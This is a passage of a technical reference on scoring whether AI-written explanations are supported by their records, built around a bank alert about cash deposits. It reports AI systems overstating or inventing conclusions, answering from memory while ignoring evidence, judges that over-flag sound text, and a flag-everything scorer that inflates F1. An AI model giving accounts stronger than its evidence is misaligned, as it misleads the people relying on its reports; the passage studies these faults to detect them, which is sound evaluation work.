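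Judges sometimes flag supported claims and sometimes miss unsupported ones. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had four large models locate unsupported material in more than 1,000 examples labelled by people. The best model had an F1 of only 0.67. The models tended to flag details that the output had left out, despite instructions to check only the facts it contained. In the bank alert, this would mean marking C1 as faulty because it does not mention the restaurant. The models also had difficulty with true statements that were absent from the source, because these agreed with what the models had learned in training.

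A newer model is not necessarily a better judge. In tests by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 accepted only 41% of the texts that contained no error, while GPT-4o with one worked example accepted 92%. Some of GPT-5's objections may have been pedantic rather than wrong, but the bank would still have to review each one.

Yu and colleagues report that their judge sometimes treats cautious evidence and a firmer restatement as equivalent when the topic is the same. A language model, like the rules, could therefore fail to flag C4. They also found that the judge flags sound answers when the records repeat or contradict one another.

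### The choice of labels

A scorer needs three labels, *supported*, *contradicted* and *not addressed*, because it can't separate C5 from C6 with only "supported" and "not supported", and it would have to guess about C5 with only "true" and "false".

The third label, "not addressed," is the hardest to establish. One passage can be enough to support or contradict a claim, but a scorer must search all the records before concluding that they do not address it. If the scorer has read only one page of a case file, the label means only that the page does not address the claim.

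None of the labels clearly fits C4. A strict judge would choose "not addressed", because nothing in the file establishes proof, and a lenient one would choose "supported", because R3 links the pattern to structuring. The instruction should state that "supported" covers the whole claim, including its strength. Otherwise two judges who read the records the same way can disagree about C4.

### Claims that need several records

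C2 and C3 each depend on two records, so a scorer that compares a claim with one record at a time will find that no record establishes either claim. Giving the judge the whole file solves this, but in a long file it may overlook a contradiction. RT4CHART, the system that Yu and colleagues built, therefore checks each claim twice:

1. Software cuts the records into overlapping chunks of 25 sentences, each sharing ten sentences with the next.
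2. A language model labels the claim against every chunk. If any chunk contradicts the claim, the provisional label is "contradicted". Otherwise, one supporting chunk is enough for "supported". If no chunk settles the matter, the label is "not addressed".
3. The model then reads the full set of records. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt points to that chunk. The model must still find its evidence again in the full text, and its new label replaces the provisional one.
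4. The software flags the whole answer if any claim in it is contradicted or not addressed.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that new users with verified identities can extend a free trial once, by seven days. One sentence in the source limits the extension to the free-trial plan, another limits it to these users, and a third sets its length. No chunk contains all three sentences, so the first check returns "not addressed" and the second corrects this to "supported". The second check can also correct a false contradiction. If a chunk ended after the sixth deposit in R1, the model might mark "nine cash deposits" as contradicted until it processed the full table.

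The tests used RAGTruth++, which has 408 answers, and RAGTruth-Enhance, which has 2,675. Both are relabelled versions of a benchmark whose original annotators missed many faults. LettuceDetect, in the third row, is a classifier that marks individual words.

| Scorer | RAGTruth++: precision, recall, F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 0.85, 0.72, 0.78 | 0.78, 0.92, 0.85 |
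| Vectara's classifier | 1.00, 0.27, 0.42 | 0.89, 0.61, 0.72 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.92, 0.23, 0.37 | 0.91, 0.55, 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini, one prompt | 0.86, 0.63, 0.73 | not reported |

The last row suggests that most of the gain over the classifiers on RAGTruth++ comes from using a language model at all. GPT-4o mini reached an F1 of 0.73 with a single prompt, without splitting the answer or the records. The second check added about 0.04 to RT4CHART's F1 on RAGTruth++ and nothing on RAGTruth-Enhance. Chunk size mattered more, as F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance fell from 0.84 to between 0.74 and 0.78 with chunks of 15 sentences.

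The choice of judge also changes the balance of errors. With GLM-4.7, a stronger open model, RT4CHART caught at least 98% of the faulty answers in both collections, but on RAGTruth-Enhance about a third of the answers it flagged were sound. With GPT-4o mini, it was much better at detecting faulty answers than at identifying contradictions, and it identified only 41% of the answers that contained one. A bank that wants to treat claims like C6 more urgently cannot rely on the "contradicted" label to find them all.

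It is safer to have a program do the arithmetic in C3 and add the result to the file as a derived record, because the judge may still miscalculate after reading the whole file.

### Locating the unsupported words

A reviewer will work faster if the scorer marks the faulty words. Yu and colleagues measure how accurately a scorer does this by comparing the characters it marks with those that people marked. Suppose a person marks only "proves" in "The pattern proves structuring". A scorer that marks the whole sentence has perfect recall, but only six of its 30 marked characters are right, so its precision is 20% and its F1 is 0.33.

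RT4CHART marks roughly a whole sentence for each faulty claim, so it also marks sound text. On RAGTruth-Enhance, it found 59% of the faulty characters with a precision of 40%. LettuceDetect marked less text and had a precision of 73%, but it found only 29% of the faulty characters. Their F1 scores were similar, at 0.48 and 0.42. For an investigator who will read the explanation anyway, a mark that is too wide does less harm than a missing one. A program that deletes whatever the scorer marks needs higher precision. If it used RT4CHART's marks, it would delete a lot of sound text.

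When GPT-4o mini had to mark the faulty words in a single prompt, its F1 for locating them on RAGTruth++ was only 0.08. RT4CHART, which checks claims separately, scored 0.40 with the same model. The difference was much smaller for judging whole answers (0.73 against 0.78), so the main benefit of checking claims separately is in locating the faults.

Some errors can't be traced to particular words, as when an explanation swaps the $84,300 and the $60,000. Peisakhovsky and colleagues therefore have the model describe each error in a separate sentence. These descriptions can cover any kind of error, but matching them to the human labels requires another language model. The researchers checked its matches against human judgement.

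### Records in a database

R1 has nine rows, but a bank's full transaction history may have millions. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can check claims against data on that scale. The benchmark has 53,368 claims about 80 real databases. The database behind a claim has 11 tables and 4.6 million records on average, far too much for a model to read. The model has to query it in SQL, the standard language for databases, and base its verdict on the results.

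Theologitis and colleagues started from a collection of questions with expert-written queries. They kept the questions whose queries draw on a large part of the data, for example by sorting, averaging or joining at least three tables. They ran each query to get the right answer, then had GPT-5 write claims that agreed with the answer, conflicted with it or went beyond the database. Three models from other companies screened the claims and removed about 14%. For example, one question asked which Californian cities had the lowest school enrolment. A claim that most families in one of them, Hyampom, choose homeschooling is "not addressed", because the database has no information about homeschooling.

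The test used about 1,000 claims, split equally among the three labels, so guessing would score 33%. Each model could run up to 20 queries per claim. Of the 30 models, 17 scored below 55%. The best were GPT-5 mini at 82.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 80.9% and Gemini 3 Flash at 80.1%. The commercial models were all smaller, cheaper versions, and the open ones had fewer than 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the largest models can do. The results are still relevant to a bank that wants a cheap model to check thousands of explanations a day.

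The two best models wrote SQL that ran successfully 93% and 99% of the time, so most of their errors came from choosing the wrong query or misreading the result. Both sometimes failed to identify claims that the data did not settle. GPT-5 mini missed 22% of these "not addressed" claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 32%. As a result, 29% of GPT-5 mini's "contradicted" verdicts were wrong. Some open models made the opposite error. Qwen3, for instance, answered "not enough info" for roughly half of the claims that the data did settle.

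A query that returns nothing can mislead the scorer. Suppose the scorer checks C6 by searching the bank's database for closed alerts with an innocent explanation. If the bank records such explanations only in case notes, as in R4, the query returns nothing, and the scorer may conclude that the records support C6. The scorer first needs to check that the database has a field for these explanations.

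### Scorers that answer from memory

A language model may also give the right verdict without using the records. The $10,000 reporting threshold is widely known, so a judge might accept C2 even if R3 were missing from the file. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this, because the verdict would be correct.

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) test whether a model relies on the evidence by removing it. They give the model a claim and a set of numbered sentences, and the model returns a verdict and the sentences it relied on. They delete those sentences and ask again, repeating this for four rounds. They use only claims that the full evidence supports or refutes, so a model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough info" once the evidence is gone.

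Their main measure is *immediate sensitivity*:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first deletion / accuracy with all the evidence)

Accuracy here means agreement with the original label, so low accuracy after a deletion is good. A sensitivity of 100% means that every previously correct verdict became wrong when the cited sentences were deleted. The next table shows the published scores for FEVER, a collection of claims about Wikipedia articles, converted to plain accuracy.

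| Model | All evidence | After first deletion | After fourth deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 96% | 1% | 0% |

GPT-4o mini had the highest initial accuracy of the four models without extra training, but it was second worst at changing its verdict. Its immediate sensitivity was 55%, compared with 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had the lowest initial accuracy. Choosing a scorer on accuracy alone could therefore favour one that is less responsive to the file's contents.

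The figures after the first deletion probably overstate the role of memory. The article may contain another sentence that supports the claim, or the model may have cited an irrelevant sentence, so that deleting it left the real evidence in place. Both possibilities become less likely with each deletion, so the 27% that remained for Llama after four deletions is stronger evidence of reliance on memory.

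Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) raised Llama's accuracy but almost eliminated its response to missing evidence. Every training example had enough evidence to settle the claim, so "not enough info" was never the right answer. The model may have stopped using that label rather than come to rely more on memory. Either way, the effect would be equally bad for a bank, because the scorer would give a verdict on C5 instead of answering "not enough info".

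Deng and colleagues address this by training on each claim twice, once with its evidence and the correct label, and once with the evidence removed and "not enough info" as the right answer. Three other language models first look for supporting sentences that the original annotators did not list, because leaving any in would make the second label wrong. The training used only FEVER, but immediate sensitivity was also between 92% and 96% on claims about science, climate and COVID-19. Initial accuracy on the climate claims was lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, at 75% compared with 84%.

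Memory helps less with data that a model is unlikely to have learned. When Theologitis and colleagues had GPT-5 mini label claims without access to the databases, its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 36.7%, close to guessing. No model could know the restaurant owner's deposits from training, so there is little risk that a model will judge C1 from memory. The risk is greater for C2, which uses a well-known rule, and for C4 and C5, because many texts associate deposits just under the threshold with crime.

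A bank can run the same test on its own files. Removing R3 should change the verdict on C2 to "not addressed", and removing R4 should change the verdict on C6 from "contradicted" to "not addressed". The bank can also alter a value. If R2 gave the expected volume as $90,000, the deposits would be 6% below it, and the scorer should mark C3 as contradicted.

### Public leaderboards

Public leaderboards for grounded answering rank language models by how well their answers keep to a given document. They do not measure how well the models judge other texts.

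FACTS Grounding gives each tested model a document and a request. In the original version, which Google DeepMind (2024) released with 1,719 examples, three language models from different companies judged each response in two steps. They first rejected responses that did not properly address the request, then checked whether the document supported the remaining ones. The final score was an average across the three judges.

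Google DeepMind (2025) published results for an updated version on 9 December 2025. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, the paper on the wider set of tests, reports grounding scores that include 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54.7% for Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score and did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that models answer from memory (76.4% against 63.2%), but it was worse at keeping to a document. These results show that a model can gain knowledge without becoming more faithful to its sources. They are a poor guide to which model to choose now because they include none released in 2026.

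Since 2023, Vectara has run a leaderboard for which each model summarises articles from a private collection. It reports how often the classifier HHEM scores a model's summaries below 0.5. If HHEM misses as many faults as it did in the tests by Yu and colleagues, the true error rates are higher than the published ones, and a model whose errors are subtle will rank too high.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues address the limits of such detectors with a second leaderboard in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. It uses a language model as the judge and shows it the faults people have marked in other models' summaries of the same article, so the judge can see which details tend to go wrong. A bank could adapt this for recurring alerts by giving its judge a few labelled explanations of earlier structuring alerts, including one in which "may indicate" had become "proves".

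## Detecting conclusions that the records do not reach

The facts in an explanation can all be correct without establishing its conclusion. In the bank alert, R1 supports C1 (nine cash deposits totalled $84,300), and R1 and R2 together support C3 (the total is about 40% above the expected monthly volume). C5 is the claim that the owner is laundering criminal proceeds, but a catering contract, or February takings that the owner banked late, would produce the same figures. A reviewer who checks only the figures will not find the fault in the step from C3 to C5.

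Language models often make this kind of mistake, even when their final decision is right. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on applying written rules to cases about benefits, contracts, regulations and basketball transfers. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions came with incomplete or faulty grounds. The standard was strict, because a model had to assess every condition in a rule even after one of them had settled the matter, so the 40.2% is not a rate of bad reasoning. In some of the failures, though, the model did draw a conclusion that the record did not support. One rule required that a soldier had probably been discharged because of a disability. The file recorded only that he had served and lost a leg, but the model wrote, "He lost a leg, likely discharged."

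General-purpose judges rarely detect incomplete reasoning. Three language models put the probability that this reasoning was complete at 0.90 or higher. Across all the correct decisions, the best of 18 existing evaluators had an AUROC of 0.57 for telling complete grounds from incomplete ones, barely better than guessing. A small model that Zhao and colleagues trained on labelled examples reached 0.69. A bank therefore needs to check each step of an explanation separately, not just ask a model whether the whole explanation is complete.

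### Writing the explanation as a chain

The first task is to list the records and earlier claims that each claim rests on. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) does this by prompting GPT-5 to identify the earlier steps that a given step directly relies on. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026), Gai, Zeng and colleagues have a model sort statements into facts, inferences and rules. This is useful because a fact needs a record, while an inference needs premises. The model then checks each statement against the question and all earlier statements. On a set of multi-step reasoning problems, the model found at least one flaw in 67.2% of the correct answers.

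The checker then takes the premises of each step as true and asks whether they entail the claim.

| Step | Rests on | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| C1: total of $84,300 | R1 | Yes |
| C2: each deposit below $10,000 | R1, R3 | Yes |
| C3: about 40% above expected volume | C1, R2 | Yes |
| C4: the pattern proves structuring | C2, R3 | No, because R3 has only "may indicate" |
| C5: the owner is laundering proceeds | C3, C4 | No, even if C4 were true |
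| C6: no earlier innocent explanation | R4 | No, because R4 shows the opposite |
| Recommendation: investigate | C2, C3, R3 | Only if the bank's policy is to investigate such patterns |

Taking the premises as true matters most for C5. Otherwise the checker might attribute C5's failure to C4, and the bank might expect better evidence of structuring to fix both. The checker must still record that C4 failed, because no later claim can rely on C4.

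The last row shows a smaller gap. R3 links the pattern to structuring, but none of the four records sets out what the bank should do about it. The bank can close this gap by adding the relevant policy paragraph to the file. The recommendation does not depend on C5, so the system can delete the accusation without changing the recommendation.

A step can fail a logic check because its writer did not cite every premise it depends on, even if the reasoning is sound. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, checked solutions to logic problems in which people had cited the premises for each step. A language model translated each step into formal logic, and a program called a solver checked whether the cited premises entailed the conclusion, meaning that they could not all be true while the conclusion was false. Of 1,305 steps, 230 failed. When Ansari and Liza repeated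 the test with all the premises of the problem, 191 of the 230 passed. In one of these, the writer concluded that a German politician had sat in two parliaments but cited only the premise about the parliaments, not the premise that he was a German politician. Of the 39 steps that still failed, 21 failed because of human reasoning errors and 18 because of errors in the translation or the dataset.

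A bank can use the same two tests. If a claim fails against its cited records but passes against the whole file, the explanation needs another citation. If it fails both, the step has a real gap. The checker should first check that the records agree, because in formal logic contradictory premises entail everything. A file with two different totals for March would entail C5 as well as C1. Ansari and Liza excluded such cases. Formal logic also handles words like "may" poorly, so for most bank files a language model or an entailment classifier will have to judge whether the claim follows from the records.

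### Four kinds of faulty step

The step from C3 to C5 needs a record that ties the money to a crime, and the file has none. The existing records concern the right customer and month, and nothing in them conflicts with the claim.

A different fault is citing evidence about the wrong thing. Suppose the explanation had cleared the owner by stating that "till receipts account for the March deposits" and citing R4, but the receipts in R4 belong to an earlier alert. A better search might find the right receipts, so the system should search again before it drops the claim.

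C6 is a contradiction, so the system should correct or withdraw the claim.

An explanation can also apply a general rule without checking its conditions. "The owner made repeated deposits under $10,000, so he structured them" uses the legal definition of structuring but skips the condition that he meant to avoid the reporting requirement. This kind of missing link is easier to repair, because the missing condition is in the text of the rule. In one of the contract cases from Zhao and colleagues, a clause protected commercial secrets and other information "designated as confidential". The model applied the designation requirement to both.

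*SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models apply written content policies, attributes many such errors to keyword matching. The models found words from a rule in a conversation but did not check who had said them or whether the rule's condition was met. They also applied exceptions because of a single phrase. How often such errors occur depends heavily on the task. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tested exceptions in professional rules, models missed an applicable exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and invoked an inapplicable one in 1.3%.

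### StepGap

*StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for systems that answer a question through a series of searches. The checker gives each faulty step one of three labels, each with its own repair. It puts a step through up to five stages and stops at the first one that can classify it.

| Stage | Question | Label if the step fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: language model | Is the step about the right subject and relation? | Contradicted claim | Retract |
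| B: language model | If the step states that the answer cannot be determined, is that correct? | Contradicted claim | Retract |
| C: language model | Is the evidence about the right subject? If so, find a short quotation that bears on the claim. | Irrelevant evidence | Search again |
| D: entailment classifier | Does the quotation entail the claim? | Contradicted claim if they conflict, missing bridge if the quotation settles nothing | Retract, or search for the link |
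| E: entailment classifier | If a final answer has no quotation, does evidence from an earlier step entail it? | Irrelevant evidence | Search again |

"Contradicted claim" is broader here than elsewhere in this reference, since it includes steps that address the wrong question.

One test question was whether the physicist Heinrich Gerhard Kuhn and the actress Elfie Pertramer came from the same country. The system found that Kuhn was "a British physicist" and Pertramer a German actress, and concluded that they came from different countries. StepGap passed both findings but labelled the conclusion a missing bridge, because "British physicist" does not establish where Kuhn came from. Kuhn was born in Germany. As with C5, only the premises were supported.

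StepGap would probably label C5 a missing bridge as well, since no quotation from R1 or R3 shows where the money came from. The bank could repair this by searching for a record of the source, and should delete the claim if it finds none.

StepGap's design has two weaknesses that matter for a bank. First, it could wrongly flag claims that draw on two records, such as C3, because stage D compares the claim with a single quotation and stage E tries earlier pieces of evidence one at a time. Ji and colleagues saw these false alarms on questions that required a comparison, such as which of two people died later. Second, an intermediate step passes automatically if stage C finds evidence about the right subject but no usable quotation.

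### The test of StepGap and the flag-everything trap

Ji and colleagues tested StepGap on 82 questions. People labelled the 181 steps in the answers, and their agreement on whether a step had a gap was 0.704 (kappa). StepGap's F1 on individual steps was 72.0 (95% interval 65.6 to 77.8), and a version that used a language model at every stage scored 70.1 (63.5 to 76.2). The difference is well within the margin of error.

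Neither score is impressive compared with that of a checker that simply flags every step. About 58% of the steps were faulty, so such a checker would have a precision of 58%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 73. StepGap is still more useful, because it leaves some sound steps unflagged. Its precision and recall imply that it caught 73% of the faulty steps and flagged about 40% of the sound ones, which would still mean many false alarms for a bank.

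Flagging everything looks even better when the score counts questions and not steps. In that version of the test, a checker gets credit for a question with a wrong answer if it flags at least one step, whichever step that is. A checker that flags everything never misses such a question, so its recall is 1. Its precision is *w*, the share of questions with wrong answers. Its F1 is therefore:

F1 = 2*w* / (1 + *w*)

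In this test *w* was 0.84, which gives an F1 of 0.91. A version built on GPT-5 mini scored 91.4 by question, against 81.2 for StepGap, by flagging 88% of the steps, all with the label "irrelevant evidence". Its F1 by step was only 69.2.

A scorer that flags every explanation gets a higher F1 when more of the test material is faulty. If 10% of a bank's explanations were faulty, this scorer would have an F1 of only 0.18, but it could look excellent on a vendor's test set of mostly faulty explanations. A bank should therefore ask what F1 a flag-everything scorer would get on the vendor's test set, and what share of sound claims the vendor's scorer flags.

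The test also gives little information about jumps like C5. Only nine of the 181 steps were true missing bridges, and the annotators' kappa for that label was 0.43. Most of the faults were failures to find relevant evidence.

### Checking steps while the system writes

StepGap can check a finished answer. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, check each step before the system writes the next one, so that a bad step can't mislead the rest. The writing model must express each step as two things and a relation between them, such as "Whiplash – directed by – Damien Chazelle". A separate model, trained for the purpose, then looks for four kinds of error in a fixed order:

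1. *Procedural:* the step repeats an earlier one or does not connect to the chain.
2. *Attribution:* the passages do not contain the thing or relation named.
3. *Logical:* the things appear in the passages, but the relation between them is wrong.
4. *Final answer:* each step is sound, but the chain does not reach the right answer.

If the checker finds an error, it returns a diagnosis and advice on how to fix the step, and the writing model tries again.

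The test used 3,000 questions that each required facts from several passages. Across five small and medium-sized models, an average of 76.7% of answers were correct without checking and 85.6% with SAFE. When the models checked their own steps, accuracy fell slightly, to 75.2%, which is a good reason for a bank not to rely only on the model that wrote an explanation to check it. The advice mattered more than the diagnosis. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 77.9% with diagnosis alone and 85.4% with advice alone.

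Kwon and colleagues also removed one necessary passage from some questions and taught the checker to report "missing evidence" and write a search query. Accuracy was 44.9% when the models answered from the incomplete passages and 85.8% when they also had the search results. Much of the benefit of detecting missing evidence may therefore come from finding that evidence.

These figures measure how many answers were right, not how many unsupported jumps the checker caught. The researchers had also removed questions for which they could find no complete chain, so every remaining question had a definite answer that the full set of passages supported. A bank file often has no such answer. No passage will establish whether the restaurant owner is a criminal, and a system that keeps trying until a step passes may settle on a claim that only looks better supported. The bank should limit the number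 of attempts and let the explanation end with "the records do not establish the source of the money".

### Asking whether a change in the evidence should change the decision

Some gaps matter more to the decision than others. Suppose an applicant must be a resident and have a job. A mistake about residency can reverse the decision only if the applicant has a job. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, trained a model to distinguish mistakes that can reverse a decision from those that cannot.

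Researchers took cases about contracts and official rules and changed one piece of evidence at a time, keeping the rule and the other evidence the same. They deleted the evidence, reversed it, weakened it, strengthened it, or replaced it with a different fact or something irrelevant. As controls, they also reworded evidence without changing its meaning and inserted irrelevant text. A language model, with human review, judged whether each edit changed the condition that the evidence concerned. A program then applied the rule to work out whether the decision should change. In 53% of the edits that changed a condition, the decision stayed the same.

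The trained model then received only the original case and predicted whether any such edit to a given piece of evidence could change the decision. It was right on 68.3% of 207 cases, compared with 63.8% for the best alternative. Answering "no" every time would have scored 59%, so the model is a weak guide to what a reviewer can skip. On an easier task, where the system received the case before and after an edit along with the original decision, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on changed and unchanged decisions) was 90.8%. However, its rate of wrongly predicting a change on the controls was 6.3 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative's.

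A bank with written escalation rules can make the edit and apply the rules itself. Suppose the policy requires an investigation when deposits stay just under the threshold and the total exceeds the expected volume. Raising the expected volume in R2 to $90,000 makes the second condition false, so the recommendation should change. If the policy required only one of the two conditions, the recommendation should stand. C5 does not affect the recommendation, because no condition in the policy mentions laundering. The bank should still remove C5, because an investigator who reads the accusation may believe it. This test shows what the rules require. To find out which records the system used, the bank would have to remove records and run the system again.

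### Unstated common knowledge

One objection to checking every step is that ordinary explanations leave a lot out. For example, C3 compares deposits made from 3 to 14 March with a monthly limit, but no record states that these dates fall within a single month. A checker that required a record for this would flag almost every explanation. But if it could add any missing premise, it would never flag anything, since even C5 follows from C3 if one adds that "restaurant owners who deposit more cash than expected are laundering money".

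The solution is to write the missing premise down and then decide whether to allow it. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), a language model writes one, two or three intermediate statements to connect a stated premise to a claim, and software translates these into logic to check the result. The same method also generated premises that left the claim unsettled or contradicted it, so a model's ability to write a connecting premise is no evidence that the premise is true. Models also add premises that play no part in proving the conclusion. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) reports finding such premises in 32.2% of its reconstructed arguments and removing them with a solver. A bank should remove them too, so that its staff only have to judge the premises that matter.

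An explanation can reasonably rely on arithmetic, the calendar and the ordinary meanings of words without a record. Legal thresholds and the bank's own policies are also common knowledge among investigators, but they can change, so they belong in the file with a date. A generalisation about how people behave should count only if a policy paragraph contains it, and only as strongly as the paragraph puts it. Facts about the particular customer always need a record. Under these rules C3 passes and C5 fails, because C5 depends on a generalisation that no policy contains. The Treasury audit of structuring seizures is also good evidence against that generalisation.

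People are most likely to judge support inconsistently when a step depends on a fact about a particular subject. In another StepGap example, the question was how many passengers an airline in Whitehorse, Canada, had handled in 2012, and the evidence gave the figure for the airport terminal. Ji and colleagues counted this as support because only one commercial airline operates from that terminal, which the quoted evidence does not state. Yet they rejected the step from "British physicist" to "from Britain", although both steps need one more fact about the subject. Accepting the first and rejecting the second requires already knowing the right answers, and a scorer has only the records. The consistent policy is to flag both until someone adds the missing fact to the file.

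## Comparing the wording with the strength of the evidence

A yes-or-no verdict makes an overstatement such as C4, the claim that the deposit pattern "proves" structuring, look either as sound as C1 or as bad as C5. It also hides partial improvements. For example, "The pattern probably indicates structuring" still goes beyond the "may indicate" in R3, but by less than "proves" does.

Checking a claim against one source at a time can fail to show that its wording is too strong for the evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, point out that every document cited for a claim can count as supporting it, even when the claim omits conditions and contrary findings from those documents. A scorer for wording therefore has to estimate the strength of the evidence as a whole and compare it with the strength of the claim.

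### Four ways to overstate a claim

A claim can be too strong in its certainty, its scope, its causal force or its statement of size.

| Part of the claim | Fits the records | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The pattern may indicate structuring. | The pattern proves structuring. |
| Scope | Nine deposits from 3 to 14 March were below the threshold. | The owner keeps his deposits below the threshold. |
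| Causal force | The deposits were all below the reporting threshold. | The reporting threshold led the owner to make smaller deposits. |
| Size | The total was about 40% above the expected monthly volume. | The total dwarfed the expected monthly volume. |

A claim that is cautious in one respect can still be too strong in another. For example, "The owner probably structures all his cash deposits" is hedged, but it generalizes from twelve days of records to all of the owner's cash deposits. It helps if the scorer identifies which part is too strong, because different problems need different corrections. A program can often check scope and size by comparing dates and figures, but checking certainty and causal force usually requires a reader or a language model.

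C4 overstates certainty. Ten more similar deposits would not justify a much stronger verb than "may indicate", because R3 already covers repeated deposits. A record of the owner's purpose, such as a teller's note that he had asked how to stay below the reporting limit, could justify one.

In AI-written summaries, researchers have studied scope the most. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates may no longer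 hold.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests one cause. A generic is a general statement without a word such as "all", "most" or "some", for example "deposits just under the threshold indicate structuring". The two language models in the study interpret generics more broadly than scientists do, so a summary may turn a loose generalisation into a sweeping one. A bank can reduce this risk by stating explicit limits in its policy paragraphs.

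### SMOOTHSCORE: rating the mismatch from 1 to 5

Singha Roy and colleagues studied research agents, which are AI systems that search for documents and write a long report with citations. They use "smoothing" for a conclusion that draws on several pieces of evidence and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. Their method, SMOOTHSCORE, has five steps:

1. *Extract the conclusions.* A language model copies out the main conclusions of a report, usually four to eight, along with their hedges and stated limits.
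2. *Collect evidence on both sides.* For each conclusion, one agent searches every cited document for support. A second, sceptical agent searches the same documents for counterexamples, limits and conditions. Both return exact quotations.
3. *Find the aspects.* The model lists the topics in the documents that bear on the conclusion, such as cost or accuracy, and merges duplicates.
4. *Group the evidence.* The model files each quotation under an aspect, whichever side it favours, so that like stands beside like.
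5. *Rate the conclusion.* A stronger model decides on the smallest change that would make the conclusion fit the evidence. That change determines the score.

| Score | Smallest sufficient change |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Revise an important part, such as the certainty, scope or comparison |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present it as mixed |
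| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The judge must weigh quotations by their relevance and directness, not by the number on each side. It must also consider the claim's wording, because a single sound counterexample refutes "this method always works", while a few failures do not count against "this method can work".

In the bank alert, the sceptical agent would contribute most. The first agent would find the amounts in R1 and the link to structuring in R3. The sceptical agent should find the "may" in R3, the cash business in R2, and the innocent explanation of a similar alert in R4. Changing "proves" to "may indicate" would repair C4, so C4 would probably score 3. C5 would probably score 5, because no rewording can make the evidence support the accusation. C6 would also score 5, so the "contradicted" label is still needed.

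Singha Roy and colleagues ran the method on seven systems, using research questions from four datasets. They treat a score of 3 or more as material overstatement. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results across the datasets.

| System | Mean score | Claims scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% |
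| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% |
| QUEST (open model) | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% |

Even the best systems overstated about a quarter of their conclusions. Scores of 5 were rare, so most of the faulty conclusions had a defensible core, as C4 does. Some went wrong by combining findings, as when one report claimed that three techniques for speeding up a model would work together, though the sources had only tested each one separately. Other conclusions used phrases that sounded too final, such as "definitively proves". The rates may be lower for short explanations based on four records, because the systems were answering open-ended questions, which make overstatement more likely.

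The human check covered only 73 claims, which two of the researchers scored without knowing which system had produced them. They gave the same score to 58% of the claims and were within one point of each other on 96%. The judge, GPT-5, agreed with the first researcher about as often, with the same score on 56% and a score within one point on 93%. However, of the claims that the judge scored 3 or more, that researcher scored only 62% as high as 3. If a bank sent every claim that the judge scored 3 or more to review, reviewers might consider more than a third of them acceptable or nearly acceptable.

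Scores also depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same score as the first researcher on only 19% of the claims, because it scored much more harshly, but it ranked the three systems in this test in the same order. A bank can therefore use such scores to compare two versions of its own system, but it should not apply one judge's cut-off of 3 to another judge's scores.

Singha Roy and colleagues also tried to reduce overstatement by giving the models the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both. The models had previously relied mostly on search extracts, with Luna opening only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. Together, the two changes cut the share of materially overstated claims from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. A bank should likewise give its writing model the whole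 policy paragraph, because the model can't match the policy's "may" if the search extract leaves it out.

### RIGOURATE: a score from 0 to 1

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measure overstatement within scientific papers. Eight language models identified 10,641 claims in the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers, looked for evidence in the rest of each paper, and scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The models scored each claim once from the paper alone and again with each peer review in view. Seeing a review raised the score by only 0.028 on average.

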